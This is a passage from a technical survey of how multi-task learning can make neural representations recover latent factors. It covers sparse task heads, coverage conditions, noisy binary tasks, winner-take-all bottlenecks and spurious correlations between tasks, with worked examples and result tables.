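This problem is bi-level because evaluating any encoder h requires first finding the best permitted head for every task. Theorem 3.1 states that every solution recovers the true factors up to permutation and scaling. The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks and the conditions for linear identifiability. It also requires that the weights within each support vary enough to rule out coincidences, such as equal weights on size and hue, and that the supports satisfy a coverage condition.

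The theorem places almost no restrictions on the distribution of the factors, which may be strongly correlated. The factors must be a function of the input but need not determine all of it, so an image may contain details that no task uses.

### The coverage condition

For every factor j, the tasks that do not use j must together use all the other factors. Equivalently, for any two factors, some task must use the first without the second. Four tasks are enough for four factors if, for example, the first task uses size and hue, the second hue and shape, the third shape and orientation, and the fourth orientation and size.

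| Factor j | Supports without j | Factors they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Size | hue and shape; shape and orientation | hue, shape, orientation |
| Hue | shape and orientation; orientation and size | size, shape, orientation |
| Shape | size and hue; orientation and size | size, hue, orientation |
| Orientation | size and hue; hue and shape | size, hue, shape |

The condition fails if the only supports are "size and hue" and "shape and orientation". Size and hue always appear together, so the one support without size does not cover hue. An encoder can then mix these two factors without making any head denser.

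The condition also fails if one factor appears in every task. Suppose the supports are {size, hue}, {size, shape} and {size, orientation}. An encoder could output size unchanged but replace hue with hue − c × size, for any number c. A task with weights w₁ on size and w₂ on hue then needs head weights w₁ + c × w₂ and w₂, which is still two weights. So size gets its own coordinate, but the other coordinates can also depend on size.

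The theorem's proof shows why to exclude these cases. By linear identifiability, the head for task weights w is v = (A⁻¹)ᵀw, so each head weight v_j is a weighted sum of the true task weights w_i. We say that factor i feeds coordinate j if w_i has a non-zero coefficient in v_j.

1. If the weights vary enough, these sums do not cancel by chance. A task therefore uses coordinate j whenever it uses a factor that feeds j.
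2. Since A⁻¹ is invertible, one can pair every factor with a different coordinate that it feeds. Each coordinate then appears in at least as many tasks as its partner factor.
3. The heads may not have more non-zero weights in total than the true task vectors. Each coordinate must therefore appear in exactly the same tasks as its partner.
4. Suppose hue also feeds the coordinate paired with size. Every task that uses hue then uses this coordinate and, by step 3, also uses size. The coverage condition rules this out, so only size feeds the coordinate.

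Random supports satisfy the condition quickly. If each of d factors enters each of T tasks independently with probability p, Lachapelle and colleagues show that the probability of failure is at most

d(d − 1)(1 − p(1 − p))^T

For the six factors of 3D Shapes and p = 0.5, this falls below 1% at 28 tasks. With 100 factors and p = 0.05, it takes 284 tasks. The coverage condition therefore does not explain why the method might need very many tasks.

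### Coincidences among a few tasks

The requirement that weights vary within a support is the reason for assuming infinitely many tasks. Lachapelle and colleagues give an example with the three task vectors (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The supports satisfy the coverage condition, but there is an encoder whose coordinates each mix all three factors, and on which the three heads are

(2, 0, 2), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 4, 4)

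Every head has two non-zero weights, the same number as its true task vector. The mixture keeps the heads this sparse only because it was chosen to fit these tasks' weights. On the same encoder, a fourth task with weights (1, 2, 0) needs the head (1, 1, 5), which has three non-zero weights.

In this example, nine tasks would be enough, with three randomly weighted tasks for each pair of factors. A coordinate that depends on only one factor appears in six of them. If a coordinate depends on two or three factors, its head weight can cancel to zero in at most two tasks, so it appears in at least seven. The true weight vectors have 18 non-zero entries in total, so each of the three coordinates must appear in exactly six tasks, which is possible only if the factors are separated. This calculation assumes exact labels and a perfect solution to the bi-level problem. In practice, noisy labels and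 imperfect optimisation increase the number of tasks needed.

### A version that can be trained

Nobody knows the true number of non-zero weights, and limiting it directly makes the optimisation intractable. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore add a penalty λ Σ_j |v_j| to each task's loss, so fitting each head becomes a lasso regression. For tasks with several outputs, the penalty acts on all of a coordinate's weights together, so the head either keeps the coordinate or drops it for every output.

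Updating the encoder requires knowing how the optimal heads change when the encoder does. Implicit differentiation calculates this from the conditions that an optimal head satisfies, without tracing every step of the head's training. Moving the penalty from the heads' objective to the encoder's makes optimisation simpler and gave very similar results.

The penalty can fall without the heads becoming sparser, because doubling the features and halving the head weights halves the penalty but leaves every prediction the same. To prevent this, Lachapelle and colleagues normalise each coordinate of the representation. Without this step, the features grew without limit, training became unstable and the heads were less sparse.

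### Correlated factors in 3D Shapes

In their 3D Shapes experiments, Lachapelle and colleagues gave every task 50 labelled images and generated new tasks continuously during training. They varied the correlation between factors from 0 to 0.99 and compared the lasso with ridge regression and with ERM-ICA, which assumes independent factors.

With a correlation of 0.9, the lasso reached an MCC of 0.96, only slightly below its 0.99 without correlation. Ridge regression reached 0.79. ERM-ICA got much worse as the correlation increased. It also did worse when random noise blurred the regular grid of factor values, while the lasso did not. All three methods recovered the factors up to a linear map unless the penalty was very strong, so they differed mainly in how well they separated the factors.

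Correlation inflates the MCC (the entangled pair in the earlier example scored 0.99), so the 0.96 alone is weak evidence of separation. The comparison with ridge regression on the same data and the test of varying one factor of the image at a time are more informative. The lasso representation appeared well separated, though less cleanly than without correlation. The ridge representation had no dominant coordinate for most factors.

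These scores also come from the best value of λ, which one can find only by comparing the representation with the true factors. Lachapelle and colleagues did not study how to choose λ without knowing those factors. They note that accuracy on held-out data is an unreliable guide to λ, because a mixed representation can predict as well as a separated one.

In further tests, they violated the coverage condition by dividing the six factors into fixed blocks, with each task using one whole block. With blocks of two, the MCC remained reasonably high, but this is a lenient test because even a 45-degree rotation of two independent factors scores 0.71. When every task used all six factors, the lasso did worse than ridge regression. Exact zeros were not essential. The results were almost the same as with sparse tasks when the task weights came from a Laplace distribution, which produces many small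 weights but no zeros.

### Sparse heads on photographs

Lachapelle and colleagues also tried sparse heads on miniImageNet, a collection of photographs for testing how well a model learns new classes from a few examples. Each task had five classes with five training images each, while the representation had 16,000 features. Making the heads about 30% sparse did not reduce accuracy on new tasks, but making them sparser did. The number of tasks that used each feature varied gradually from a few to many, which suggests that tasks reused features in different combinations.

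The true factors of these photographs are unknown, so the experiment cannot show whether the features match them. The training procedure also differed from the one in Theorem 3.1, because it fitted the heads on one set of examples and updated the encoder on another. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that a similar theorem holds for this procedure.

### The cost in tasks

Chen and colleagues criticise this approach because the experiments used more than 100,000 tasks and bi-level problems are hard to solve. At 50 labels per task, 100,000 tasks require 5 million labels, about ten for every image in 3D Shapes. A computer can generate that many labels from known factors, but few real datasets contain 100,000 different labels. Chen and colleagues say their method needs considerably fewer tasks, though it relies on a specific causal model.

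They also object that Proposition 2.2, the result that unregularised heads predict equally well from mixed and separated factors, assumes h(x) = Az without specifying when maximum likelihood achieves it. The linear identifiability theorem in the appendix by Lachapelle and colleagues largely answers this, since it applies to heads that fit the label distributions perfectly, regularised or not.

### Sharing when the number of factors is unknown

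Theorem 3.1 uses an encoder with exactly d coordinates, which leaves none for a second copy of a factor. In practice, d is usually unknown, and a cautious choice is to use too many coordinates. Sparse heads do not prevent the encoder from storing copies of factors in the extra coordinates. Suppose two coordinates contain size, and one task uses the first while another uses the second. Each head has one non-zero weight, as it would if both tasks shared a single coordinate.

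Copies make a factor harder to remove, because one has to find all of them. An encoder can also split a factor, for example by representing small sizes in one coordinate and large sizes in another.

Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, add a second penalty to discourage this. When fitting the heads, they minimise the prediction loss plus

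α × (average absolute head weight) + β × H, with H = −Σ_m p_m log p_m

Here p_m is coordinate m's share of the total absolute weight across a batch of tasks. The entropy H is low when a few coordinates have most of the weight. If the two tasks use different copies of size with equal weights, both shares are 0.5 and H is 0.69. If both tasks use the same copy, H is 0. The average absolute weight is the same in both cases, so only the second penalty is lower when the tasks share a copy.

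As in the miniImageNet experiment, training uses some of each task's examples to fit its head and others to update the encoder.

### What Proposition 2.1 guarantees

Fumero and colleagues prove that tasks can identify the factors if each task uses only a few of them and tasks share factors, even when the encoder has more coordinates than there are factors. A task's labels may depend on its factors in any way, not just linearly. For each factor, two random tasks must have a positive probability of either sharing only that factor or differing in that single factor. For example, a task on size and hue and a task on hue and shape share only hue.

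The result recovers each factor up to an unknown invertible function. For instance, a learned coordinate might equal size cubed, whereas the theorem for linear heads allows only a change of scale.

This condition on supports is weaker than the coverage condition, but Fumero and colleagues also assume that the factors are independent. Suppose one task uses size and another uses size and hue. The tasks share only size and differ only in hue, so they satisfy their condition. They fail the coverage condition because no task uses hue without size. Sparse linear heads would therefore allow an encoder whose first output is size and whose second is hue − c × size. The independence assumption excludes this encoder because its two outputs are correlated.

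The proof shows that enough information exists to identify the factors, but it does not provide a training method or show that minimising the two penalties finds the factors. Fumero and colleagues treat the penalties as practical approximations to the proposition's conditions and test them experimentally.

### Three factors in six coordinates

Fumero and colleagues trained networks on 18 fixed yes-or-no tasks from dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes that vary in shape, size, angle and position. The tasks formed two groups. Those in the first group all depended on the same two factors, and those in the second all depended on one of these and a third factor. The encoder had six coordinates for the three factors, and other factors could correlate spuriously with the labels. The score below is DCI disentanglement, which measures from 0 to 100 how far each learned coordinate is important for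 only one true factor.

| Penalties | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|
| None | 27.8 |
| Sparsity only | 71.9 |
| Sparsity and sharing, β = 0.2 | 98.8 |
| Sparsity and sharing, β = 0.4 | 30.5 |

With the sparsity penalty alone, the heads selected the right factors for each task, but some factors were spread over several coordinates. Adding the sharing penalty largely corrected this. When β was above about 0.25, the sharing penalty was too strong, so the tasks used too few coordinates and the factors became mixed again. The same experiment on 3D Shapes gave 67.0 with the sparsity penalty alone and 95.9 with both penalties.

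Surplus coordinates may not fully explain the gap between 71.9 and 98.8. One factor appeared in all 18 tasks, which violates the coverage condition. Sparse linear heads would then allow other coordinates to encode that factor too, even if the encoder had exactly three coordinates. Testing an encoder with three coordinates, or tasks whose supports satisfy the condition, would separate the two explanations.

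Chen and colleagues criticise both papers over the number of tasks needed, but in this experiment 18 tasks were enough to separate three factors almost completely. It remains unclear how the required number of tasks grows with the number of factors.

Fumero and colleagues also used random sparse tasks from four image datasets to compare networks with and without the penalties. The datasets include SmallNORB, which contains photographs of toys, and Cars3D, which contains images of car models from different angles.

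| Dataset | DCI without penalties | DCI with both | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSprites | 16.6 | 69.9 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| 3D Shapes | 44.4 | 87.7 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| SmallNORB | 16.5 | 55.8 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| Cars3D | 60.5 | 92.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

The penalties greatly improved separation but hardly changed accuracy on data from the training distribution, as the theory predicts. High accuracy on the training tasks is therefore not evidence that the factors have been separated.

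### New combinations of factors

A representation that separates the factors should help with tasks that combine them in new ways. Fumero and colleagues trained on tasks that each used at most two factors of a DSprites variant, then tested on 100 random tasks that used three, four or five. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent. These test tasks have equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so guessing gives about 50%.

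| Factors per task | Without penalties | With both penalties | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks, up to 2 | 88.7 | 93.2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 72.6 | 83.0 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 63.3 | 78.8 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 59.9 | 76.8 | 16.9 |

The advantage grew as the tasks differed more from those seen in training. The factors were only partly separated, with a DCI score of 59.4 compared with less than 30 without penalties, so the benefit does not require near-perfect separation.

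The result does not prove that separation caused the improvement. The encoder trained without penalties may have lost information that the larger tasks needed, or it may have kept that information in a mixed form that a head could not learn to use from a few examples. Measuring how well a linear map recovers the true factors from each encoder's output would help distinguish these cases. Fumero and colleagues also report that their method is mostly more accurate than ERM on real data with shifted test distributions.

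They say the main limitation is that every task uses the same α and β. A task that depends on ten factors may need a weaker sparsity penalty than one that depends on two.

### Shared factors as an invariance

Yao and colleagues treat the block of factors that two tasks share as an invariance, and their framework covers the results of both Lachapelle and colleagues and Fumero and colleagues. In Theorem 3.1, Yao and colleagues prove that a representation recovers a shared block separately from everything else if it preserves the known invariance between the tasks and retains all the information in the block. Factors within the same block can remain mixed with one another, so only blocks with a single factor give full separation.

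The number of tasks matters for the second constraint. If every shared label depends only on size + hue, the encoder can predict the labels without retaining size and hue separately, however clearly the two tasks overlap. The theorem assumes that the learned block keeps the information about both factors, and does not give the number of labels that would guarantee this.

The theorem also assumes that one knows which tasks share a block and how many factors the block contains. Yao and colleagues note that a sharing or sparsity constraint can sometimes replace knowing the block's size. Factors outside every shared block are generally not identifiable, but they become so if they are independent of the shared factors and the encoder preserves all the information in the input.

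### From a generalist to a specialist representation

Some applications need only the group of factors relevant to one task. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, study when a model can isolate this group without separating the factors inside it. They consider sequences such as videos, in which different tasks are active at different times, but their result also covers independent examples. Neither the labels nor the inputs need to be linear in the factors.

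Zheng and colleagues call a model a generalist if it fits the data without any limit on which latent variables each task may use. Their Proposition 2 shows that such a model uses at least as many latent variables for a task as the task needs. In the two-factor example, a task that depends only on size uses both coordinates when they are size + hue and size − hue. Zheng and colleagues conclude that generalists tend to retain more than a task requires, although the proposition does not prove that they must.

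Theorem 2 adds a sparsity constraint, under which the total number of links between tasks and latent variables must not exceed the true number. The learned variables for each task are then an invertible function of the true relevant variables and do not depend on the irrelevant ones. For a task that depends on size and hue, the learned variables may be any invertible mixture of the two, but they cannot depend on floor hue.

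The theorem requires the effect of the factors on the label to vary between inputs. For each task, the label's gradient, which lists how strongly each relevant factor affects the label, must take as many linearly independent values across inputs as there are relevant factors. The label size × hue meets this condition because its gradient is (hue, size), which varies. The label 3 × size + 2 × hue has the gradient (3, 2) everywhere, so the theorem does not cover it or any other linear label that depends on two or more factors. In the theory of Lachapelle and colleagues, labels are linear and the variation comes from different tasks having different weights.

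Zheng and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data in which a fifth of the latent variables were relevant. With a penalty on the links between tasks and variables, the learned group explained most of the variation in the relevant variables and little of that in the irrelevant ones. They also trained an image generator on pictures of cats, with tasks such as wearing glasses, a hat or a tie. Changing the variables for one task changed mainly the intended accessory when the penalty was used, but also changed features such as colour when it was not. They compared the images by eye because the true factors of the pictures are unknown. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and Zheng and colleagues do not establish how many examples the method needs.

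## Learning from yes-or-no tasks with noisy observations

A yes-or-no label carries much less information than a real-valued one. If the question is whether an object's size exceeds 0.5, the label is the same for sizes of 0.6 and 0.9. Such labels can still force a model to represent all d latent factors, and d linearly independent tasks are enough, as with real-valued labels. This works because noise in the inputs makes the answer uncertain, so the best probability the model can give depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between yes and no.

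### From probabilities to distances

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, study a standard problem from neuroscience called evidence accumulation. In each trial, a point z with d factors stays fixed while the model receives m noisy measurements of it. Each measurement adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every factor. The result then passes through an unknown map, which may be highly nonlinear but never gives the same output for two different points. Task t asks whether

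w_t · z > b_t

where w_t is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary and b_t sets the boundary's position.

Let μ be the average of the m measurements before the nonlinear map. The map loses no information, so an ideal model can undo it and compute μ. Given the measurements, the true point has a Gaussian distribution around μ with standard deviation σ/√m in every direction. The probability of a yes is the share of this distribution on the yes side:

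p_t = Φ(r_t √m / σ), where r_t = w_t · μ − b_t

Here r_t is the signed distance from the boundary to μ, and Φ(s) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below s. Since Φ always increases, the formula also works backwards:

r_t = (σ/√m) Φ⁻¹(p_t)

Each training label is either yes or no. But trials with the same μ have true points on both sides of the boundary, so their labels are mixed, and the usual classification loss is lowest when the output equals the share of those labels that are yes.

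The guarantee can fail if the noise is added after the map rather than before it, as with sensor noise in the pixels of an image. The map may fold the factor space like a crumpled sheet of paper, so a small amount of noise can move an observation off the sheet and close to a point that is far away along its surface.

### Locating a point from two boundaries

In most of the experiments σ is 0.2 and m is 20, so σ/√m is 0.045. Suppose there are two factors and two tasks. The first task asks whether z₁ > 0, and the second whether 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ > 0.1. If an ideal classifier outputs 84% and 97.7%, μ lies one standard deviation beyond the first boundary and two beyond the second, which means distances of 0.045 and 0.089. Therefore

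μ₁ = 0.045

0.6μ₁ + 0.8μ₂ = 0.1 + 0.089

and μ₂ is 0.20. Each distance confines μ to a line parallel to one of the boundaries, and the two lines cross at a single point. If the boundaries were parallel, the lines would never cross at a single point, and μ could be anywhere along them.

For k tasks, stack the vectors w_t as the rows of a matrix W. The equations become Wμ = r + b, with the solution

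μ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(r + b), where r = (σ/√m) Φ⁻¹(p)

Theorem 3.1 of Vafidis and colleagues states that if W has rank d and σ is greater than zero, then for any classifier that outputs the correct probabilities:

- its internal state determines μ, the best available estimate of the factors;
- a linear map can approximately read μ from that state, if the output function is sigmoid-like;
- the directions along which one reads the different factors become orthogonal when k is much larger than d and the boundaries are random.

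The first part follows from the formula, since the internal state determines the outputs and the outputs determine μ. It holds for any architecture. Using the formula requires knowing the boundaries and the noise level. Without them, the outputs determine the factors only up to an invertible linear map and a constant shift, so the factors are recovered to essentially the same degree as with real-valued tasks.

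The second part relies on Φ resembling the sigmoid function, which turns a network's last weighted sum u into a probability. If p = sigmoid(u), then Φ⁻¹(p) is approximately 0.59u, so the distance is nearly linear in u. This approximation is very accurate at p = 88%, but it overstates the distance by about half at p = 99.995%, so it works best for points near the boundaries.

The probabilities that real classifiers output contain errors. Vafidis and colleagues argue that if these errors are independent and average to zero, the error in the estimate of μ shrinks roughly as 1/√k. The argument is approximate because Φ⁻¹ magnifies errors in probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the magnified errors may not average out.

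### Why the argument fails without noise

Without noise, the correct probability is always 0 or 1, so we can learn only which side of the boundary a point is on. The distance formula then multiplies zero by infinity. Even with noise, large distances from the boundary are hard to learn, as the probabilities for 20 measurements show.

| Distance from the boundary | σ = 0 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
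| 0.05 | 100% | 86.8% | 71.2% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 98.7% | 86.8% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 99.9996% | 98.7% |

With σ = 0.2, only about four trials in a million at a distance of 0.2 from a boundary have a label that contradicts the measurements. The recurrent networks trained on 1.6 million trials, so their training data included almost no such labels. More noise brings more points into the range where the labels reveal distance. Adding boundaries does too, because each point is then more likely to lie close to one.

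Vafidis and colleagues confirmed the effect of noise by increasing its level, σ, during training while always testing at 0.2. The networks classified less accurately during training, but their representations generalised better. Training on three tasks with more noise worked about as well as training on twelve with less. Having the network report the accumulated evidence for each boundary, instead of a yes or no, also helped when there were few tasks, as expected if distance from the boundary is the useful signal.

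### Orthogonal directions instead of separate coordinates

Elsewhere in this literature, a disentangled representation usually has one factor per coordinate. Vafidis and colleagues call a representation disentangled if it encodes the factors along orthogonal directions, and they also test whether the coding is linear. The coordinates (size + hue)/√2 and (size − hue)/√2 meet this standard, although each mixes both factors. Individual units in their trained networks responded to both factors, so these networks could score poorly on a metric such as the MCC.

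In the example with two boundaries, the directions for reading the two factors from the outputs are 121 degrees apart. The inner products of these directions are the entries of (WᵀW)⁻¹. If many boundaries have random orientations, WᵀW is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the directions are nearly orthogonal. How evenly the boundaries are spread matters more than how many there are, since two perpendicular boundaries are enough to make the directions orthogonal.

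This proof applies to the weighted sums just before the output function, one per task. The angles can be different in a hidden layer with other dimensions, because the output weights can correct for them. The angles in hidden layers therefore have to be measured experimentally.

### Recurrent networks and small transformers

For their main experiments, Vafidis and colleagues drew two factors uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5 and passed the noisy measurements through a fixed random network with 40 outputs. A recurrent network of 64 units processed the measurements one after another and answered all tasks at the end of each trial. They then froze the recurrent network and fitted a linear decoder to predict the factors from its units. To test OOD generalisation, they fitted the decoder on three quadrants of the factor space and tested it on the fourth.

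The decoder's median r² was 0.96 on a quadrant left out of its training and 0.97 when it was trained on all four. Measurement noise limits any method to about 0.976 here. However, the recurrent network had been trained on the whole square, including the quadrant withheld from the decoder, so this test shows that its representation is linear but not that the encoder extrapolates.

In a more direct test, the encoder was trained on 24 tasks with strongly correlated factors, which left parts of the square almost empty, and then tested on points spread evenly over the square. The scores stayed high up to a correlation of about 0.97 and dropped sharply at exactly 1. The drop matches the earlier result that no number of tasks can separate two factors that are always equal.

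The number of tasks had the predicted effect. With fewer tasks than factors, decoders generalised poorly to the unseen regions. Scores rose once there were as many tasks as factors, abruptly when there were few factors and more gradually when there were many. More tasks also narrowed the gap between seen and unseen quadrants. The angles between the factors' directions approached 90 degrees only when the recurrent networks had many more tasks than factors.

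The transformers needed fewer tasks. They used the GPT-2 architecture, but with a single layer, 64 dimensions and numerical inputs instead of words. With two factors, they generalised very well from two tasks, and with more factors, they did almost perfectly whenever there were at least as many tasks as factors. The directions representing the factors were also nearly orthogonal once there were that many tasks. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the abilities of large transformers, but networks this small, trained on independent measurements, are weak evidence about language models.

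Other changes to the set-up did little harm. The median r² on the unseen quadrant was 0.96 with the noise in one factor doubled, and 0.95 with noise that was correlated over time or asymmetrically distributed. It was 0.94 when the linear tasks alternated with tasks of deciding whether z₁ × z₂ exceeds a threshold, which the theorem does not cover.

Answering the tasks together mattered. In a comparison, a network received a cue for one of two tasks and answered only that one. Although the two boundaries were perpendicular and the inputs did not pass through the nonlinear map, the network learned a separate one-dimensional solution for each task, and no decoder could recover both factors.

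### Linear coding without input noise

Linear coding had already appeared in feedforward networks with no input noise. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, scrambled five Gaussian factors into a representation with close to 200 effective dimensions. They trained networks on random yes-or-no tasks, then fitted decoders on one half of the factor space and tested them on the other. Classifiers for new tasks exceeded 90% accuracy once the networks were trained on eight tasks, and r² for the factor values exceeded 0.8 once they were trained on nine. Networks trained on only one or two tasks represented little beyond what those tasks needed.

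Their explanation is that gradient descent tends to strengthen the directions in the representation along which the task labels mainly vary. If W contains the task vectors, the labels are sign(Wz), and the last layer must supply features from which linear heads can approximate them. The labels of k random linear tasks vary mainly along min(k, d) directions, because the tasks all depend on the same d factors. Since the strengthening is only a tendency, it does not guarantee recovery.

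Scores above 0.8 do not show that the networks recovered the factors completely, so the result may not conflict with the need for noise. If every boundary passes through the origin, as in the formula that Johnston and Fusi analyse, doubling all the factors changes no label. The labels then contain no information about the length of z. But a representation that kept only the direction of z would still reach an r² of 0.91 for five Gaussian factors.

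Johnston and Fusi also tested tasks that do not follow the factors. They divided the factor space into a grid and assigned each cell a random yes or no. Networks trained only on these grid tasks did not learn linear coding. Networks also trained on 15 linear tasks still learned strongly linear coding, even with more than 45 grid tasks, though the coding was somewhat less linear than without the grid tasks.

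Training often does not produce perfectly linear coding. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure linearity for two yes-or-no factors, such as shape and colour. Their score α is the cosine of the angle between the direction from red circles to red squares and the direction from blue circles to blue squares. Earlier work proved that α is 1 in the last layer at the lowest possible training loss. But when Yang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 3D Shapes, α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

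For linear networks with symmetric data, Yang and colleagues calculate the final value:

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

The ratio ν_x measures how strongly the inputs vary with the particular combination of shape and colour, relative to how strongly they vary with shape alone. The ratio ν_y does the same for the training targets. If the targets are the individual factors, ν_y is 0 and α is 1. If ν_x is 1 and ν_y is only 0.04, α falls to 0.67. This drop can raise the error rate of a shape classifier fitted on red objects and applied to blue ones from 2.3% to 9.1%, if the two blue classes each lie two standard deviations from their midpoint.

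In networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, α depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Yang and colleagues suggest this is one reason networks with the smoother tanh function often develop more linear coding.

### Which representation suits a simple classifier

Orthogonal directions bring no advantage to an unregularised linear head, but a simpler learning rule does benefit from them. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, analyse a classifier whose weights are the average of y × h(x) over n labelled examples, with labels y of −1 or +1. With balanced labels, it compares each input with the difference between the two class averages. For many factors and random linear tasks, the average error rate is

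E = (1/π) arctan √(π/(2nc²D) + 1/f + 1/s − 1)

The four quantities describe the geometry of the representation, and increasing any of them alone reduces the error:

- c is the overall correlation between the representation and the factors;
- D is the effective number of dimensions that the representation occupies;
- f is high when different factors have orthogonal directions of similar strength;
- s is high when noise avoids those directions.

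More examples shrink only the term with c and D. Suppose many independent factors have equal variance, and the representation stores each pair z₁ and z₂ without noise as 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂. Then f is 0.61, and the error stays at about 21% however many examples there are. A linear classifier that could adjust its weights freely would make no errors.

In this theory, the best representation gives orthogonal directions to factors that vary independently. With few examples, the classifier has too little data to learn the weights of low-variance factors, which affect the average task least, so the best representation also shrinks them. With more examples, it expands them. The formula predicted error rates well for trained networks and for recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) reports that the version since published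 in *Nature Neuroscience* adds recordings from rats, whose neural activity changed during learning as the theory predicts. The theory covers new tasks on inputs from the same distribution, so it does not predict errors when that distribution shifts.

### Forcing each group of units to choose

When the factors are categories, such as colour or shape, restricting the representation can separate them completely. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) divides the encoder's last layer into groups of units. In each group, the unit with the largest value outputs 1 and the others output 0. Linear heads with sigmoid outputs then predict each task's answer from these zeros and ones.

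They write each factor as a list with a 1 for the current category and a 0 for the others. The training target is the exact probability of a yes, which equals the sigmoid of a weighted sum of these entries. These targets directly provide the graded information that Vafidis and colleagues obtain through noise.

Theorem 1 covers factors with equal numbers of categories and an encoder with one group per factor and one unit per category. If the network gives the correct probability for every combination of categories, and the task matrix has full rank, each group represents one factor and each unit one category. Only the order of groups and of units within them remains unknown. The factors therefore need no sparse tasks to become separate. The proof has three steps:

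1. With enough independent tasks, every entry of the true factor lists, such as "is red", is a weighted sum of the units' outputs.
2. Changing the winner in one group can only move this sum between 0 and 1. If the choice of winner mattered in two groups, the sum could take three different values, so it matters in only one group.
3. With five colours, "is red" holds for a fifth of all combinations, and each unit wins in a fifth of them. Exactly one unit must therefore represent "is red".

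For five factors with five categories each, the full-rank condition requires 25 tasks, but 20 were enough in the experiments. One explanation is that exactly one entry in each list is 1, so four entries determine the fifth, leaving only 5 × 4 = 20 free numbers. With 15 tasks or fewer, no run fitted the probabilities exactly. The correct representation would have fitted them, so the failure was in the training.

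The method is hard to train even with enough tasks, because choosing a winner has no useful gradient. Gutheil and colleagues used an approximate gradient and added random noise to the choice. Still, only three of five runs succeeded with 20 tasks, two of five with 25, and three of five with 30. Every successful run separated all the categories.

### Tests on unseen combinations

In practice, the number of categories is unknown, so Gutheil and colleagues also gave each group ten units, for factors with three to nine categories, and trained on 50 tasks. Four of five runs separated all the categories, often with several units sharing one category. The researchers then trained new classifiers on the learned representation and compared them with classifiers trained on the scrambled inputs. The table gives the AUROC for a new task.

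| Combinations in the test | Training examples | Winner-take-all representation | Scrambled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random new combinations | 100 | 0.993 | 0.796 |
| Random new combinations | 4,400 | 1.000 | 0.973 |
| Two values never seen together | 100 | 0.987 | 0.737 |
| Two values never seen together | 4,400 | 1.000 | 0.917 |

The last row is weaker evidence about new combinations than it appears, because the classifier on scrambled inputs also scored only 0.917 on its own training examples, so it had trouble with the task in general. A third test isolates generalisation better. The first factor, which did not affect the label, had the same value in every training example and took other values in the test. The classifier on scrambled inputs scored 0.936 in training and 0.864 in the test, while the one on the winner-take-all representation scored 0.999 in the test.

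In all these tests, the combinations were new only to the final classifier, because the encoder had trained on samples from the full range of combinations. The comparison also lacks an ordinary multi-task encoder, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from the winner-take-all layer and how much from training on 50 tasks.

Gutheil and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,920 dSprites images that varied in shape, colour and position. They added a penalty on the head weights, and the separation was weaker without it. Three of five runs separated all 29 categories, and the others separated 26 and 28. They also tested the classifier on combinations of rectangles with three colours that never appeared on rectangles in its training data. With 1,000 training examples, the AUROC was 1.000 on the learned representation and 0.938 on the raw images. With 100 examples, the scores were 0.794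 and 0.562.

The run that separated only 26 categories had an average error of 0.00020 on the training tasks' probabilities, almost the same as the 0.00018 to 0.00019 of the fully successful runs. Someone who didn't know the true factors could not have identified this run from its error.

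## How additional tasks can introduce spurious features

In the theory of recovery from linear tasks, an additional task is at worst redundant. In practice, it can make predictions for another task less accurate, which researchers call negative transfer. This may happen because the encoder is too small to serve every task. A large encoder can also cause negative transfer, because it represents the causes of every task's label, and the head for one task can use the causes of another task's label.

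### When one task's cause predicts another task's label

*Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that learns to recognise both cows and landscapes. The landscape task needs the background, so the shared encoder has to represent it. If most cows in the training photographs stand in pastures, the cow classifier can also use the background, in which case it does badly on cows beside a river. A hidden variable that makes the two labels occur together is called a label-label confounder.

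In their model, the labels Y_a and Y_b are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and they agree with probability m. Each label generates its own factor:

F_a = μ_a Y_a + noise

F_b = μ_b Y_b + noise

The factor F_b is related to Y_a only through Y_b. With single-number factors, μ_a = μ_b = 1 and noise of variance 1, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that Y_a is +1:

2F_a + g(F_b), where g(F) = log [(m e^F + (1 − m) e^(−F)) / (m e^(−F) + (1 − m) e^F)]

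Hu and colleagues invert this ratio in their appendix, but their conclusion still holds. The term g(F_b) is zero only when m = 0.5. At m = 1 it equals 2F_b, so the best classifier gives both factors the same weight.

Suppose the labels agree in 90% of the training examples. For an image with F_a = −0.5 and F_b = 1.5, the probability that Y_a is +1 is 27% based on F_a alone and 70% based on both factors. The table shows how accurately a classifier trained at 90% agreement predicts Y_a on new data.

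| Examples in which the labels agree | Accuracy with both factors | Accuracy with F_a alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 88.8% | 84.1% |
| 72% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 50% | 78.3% | 84.1% |
| 10% | 67.7% | 84.1% |

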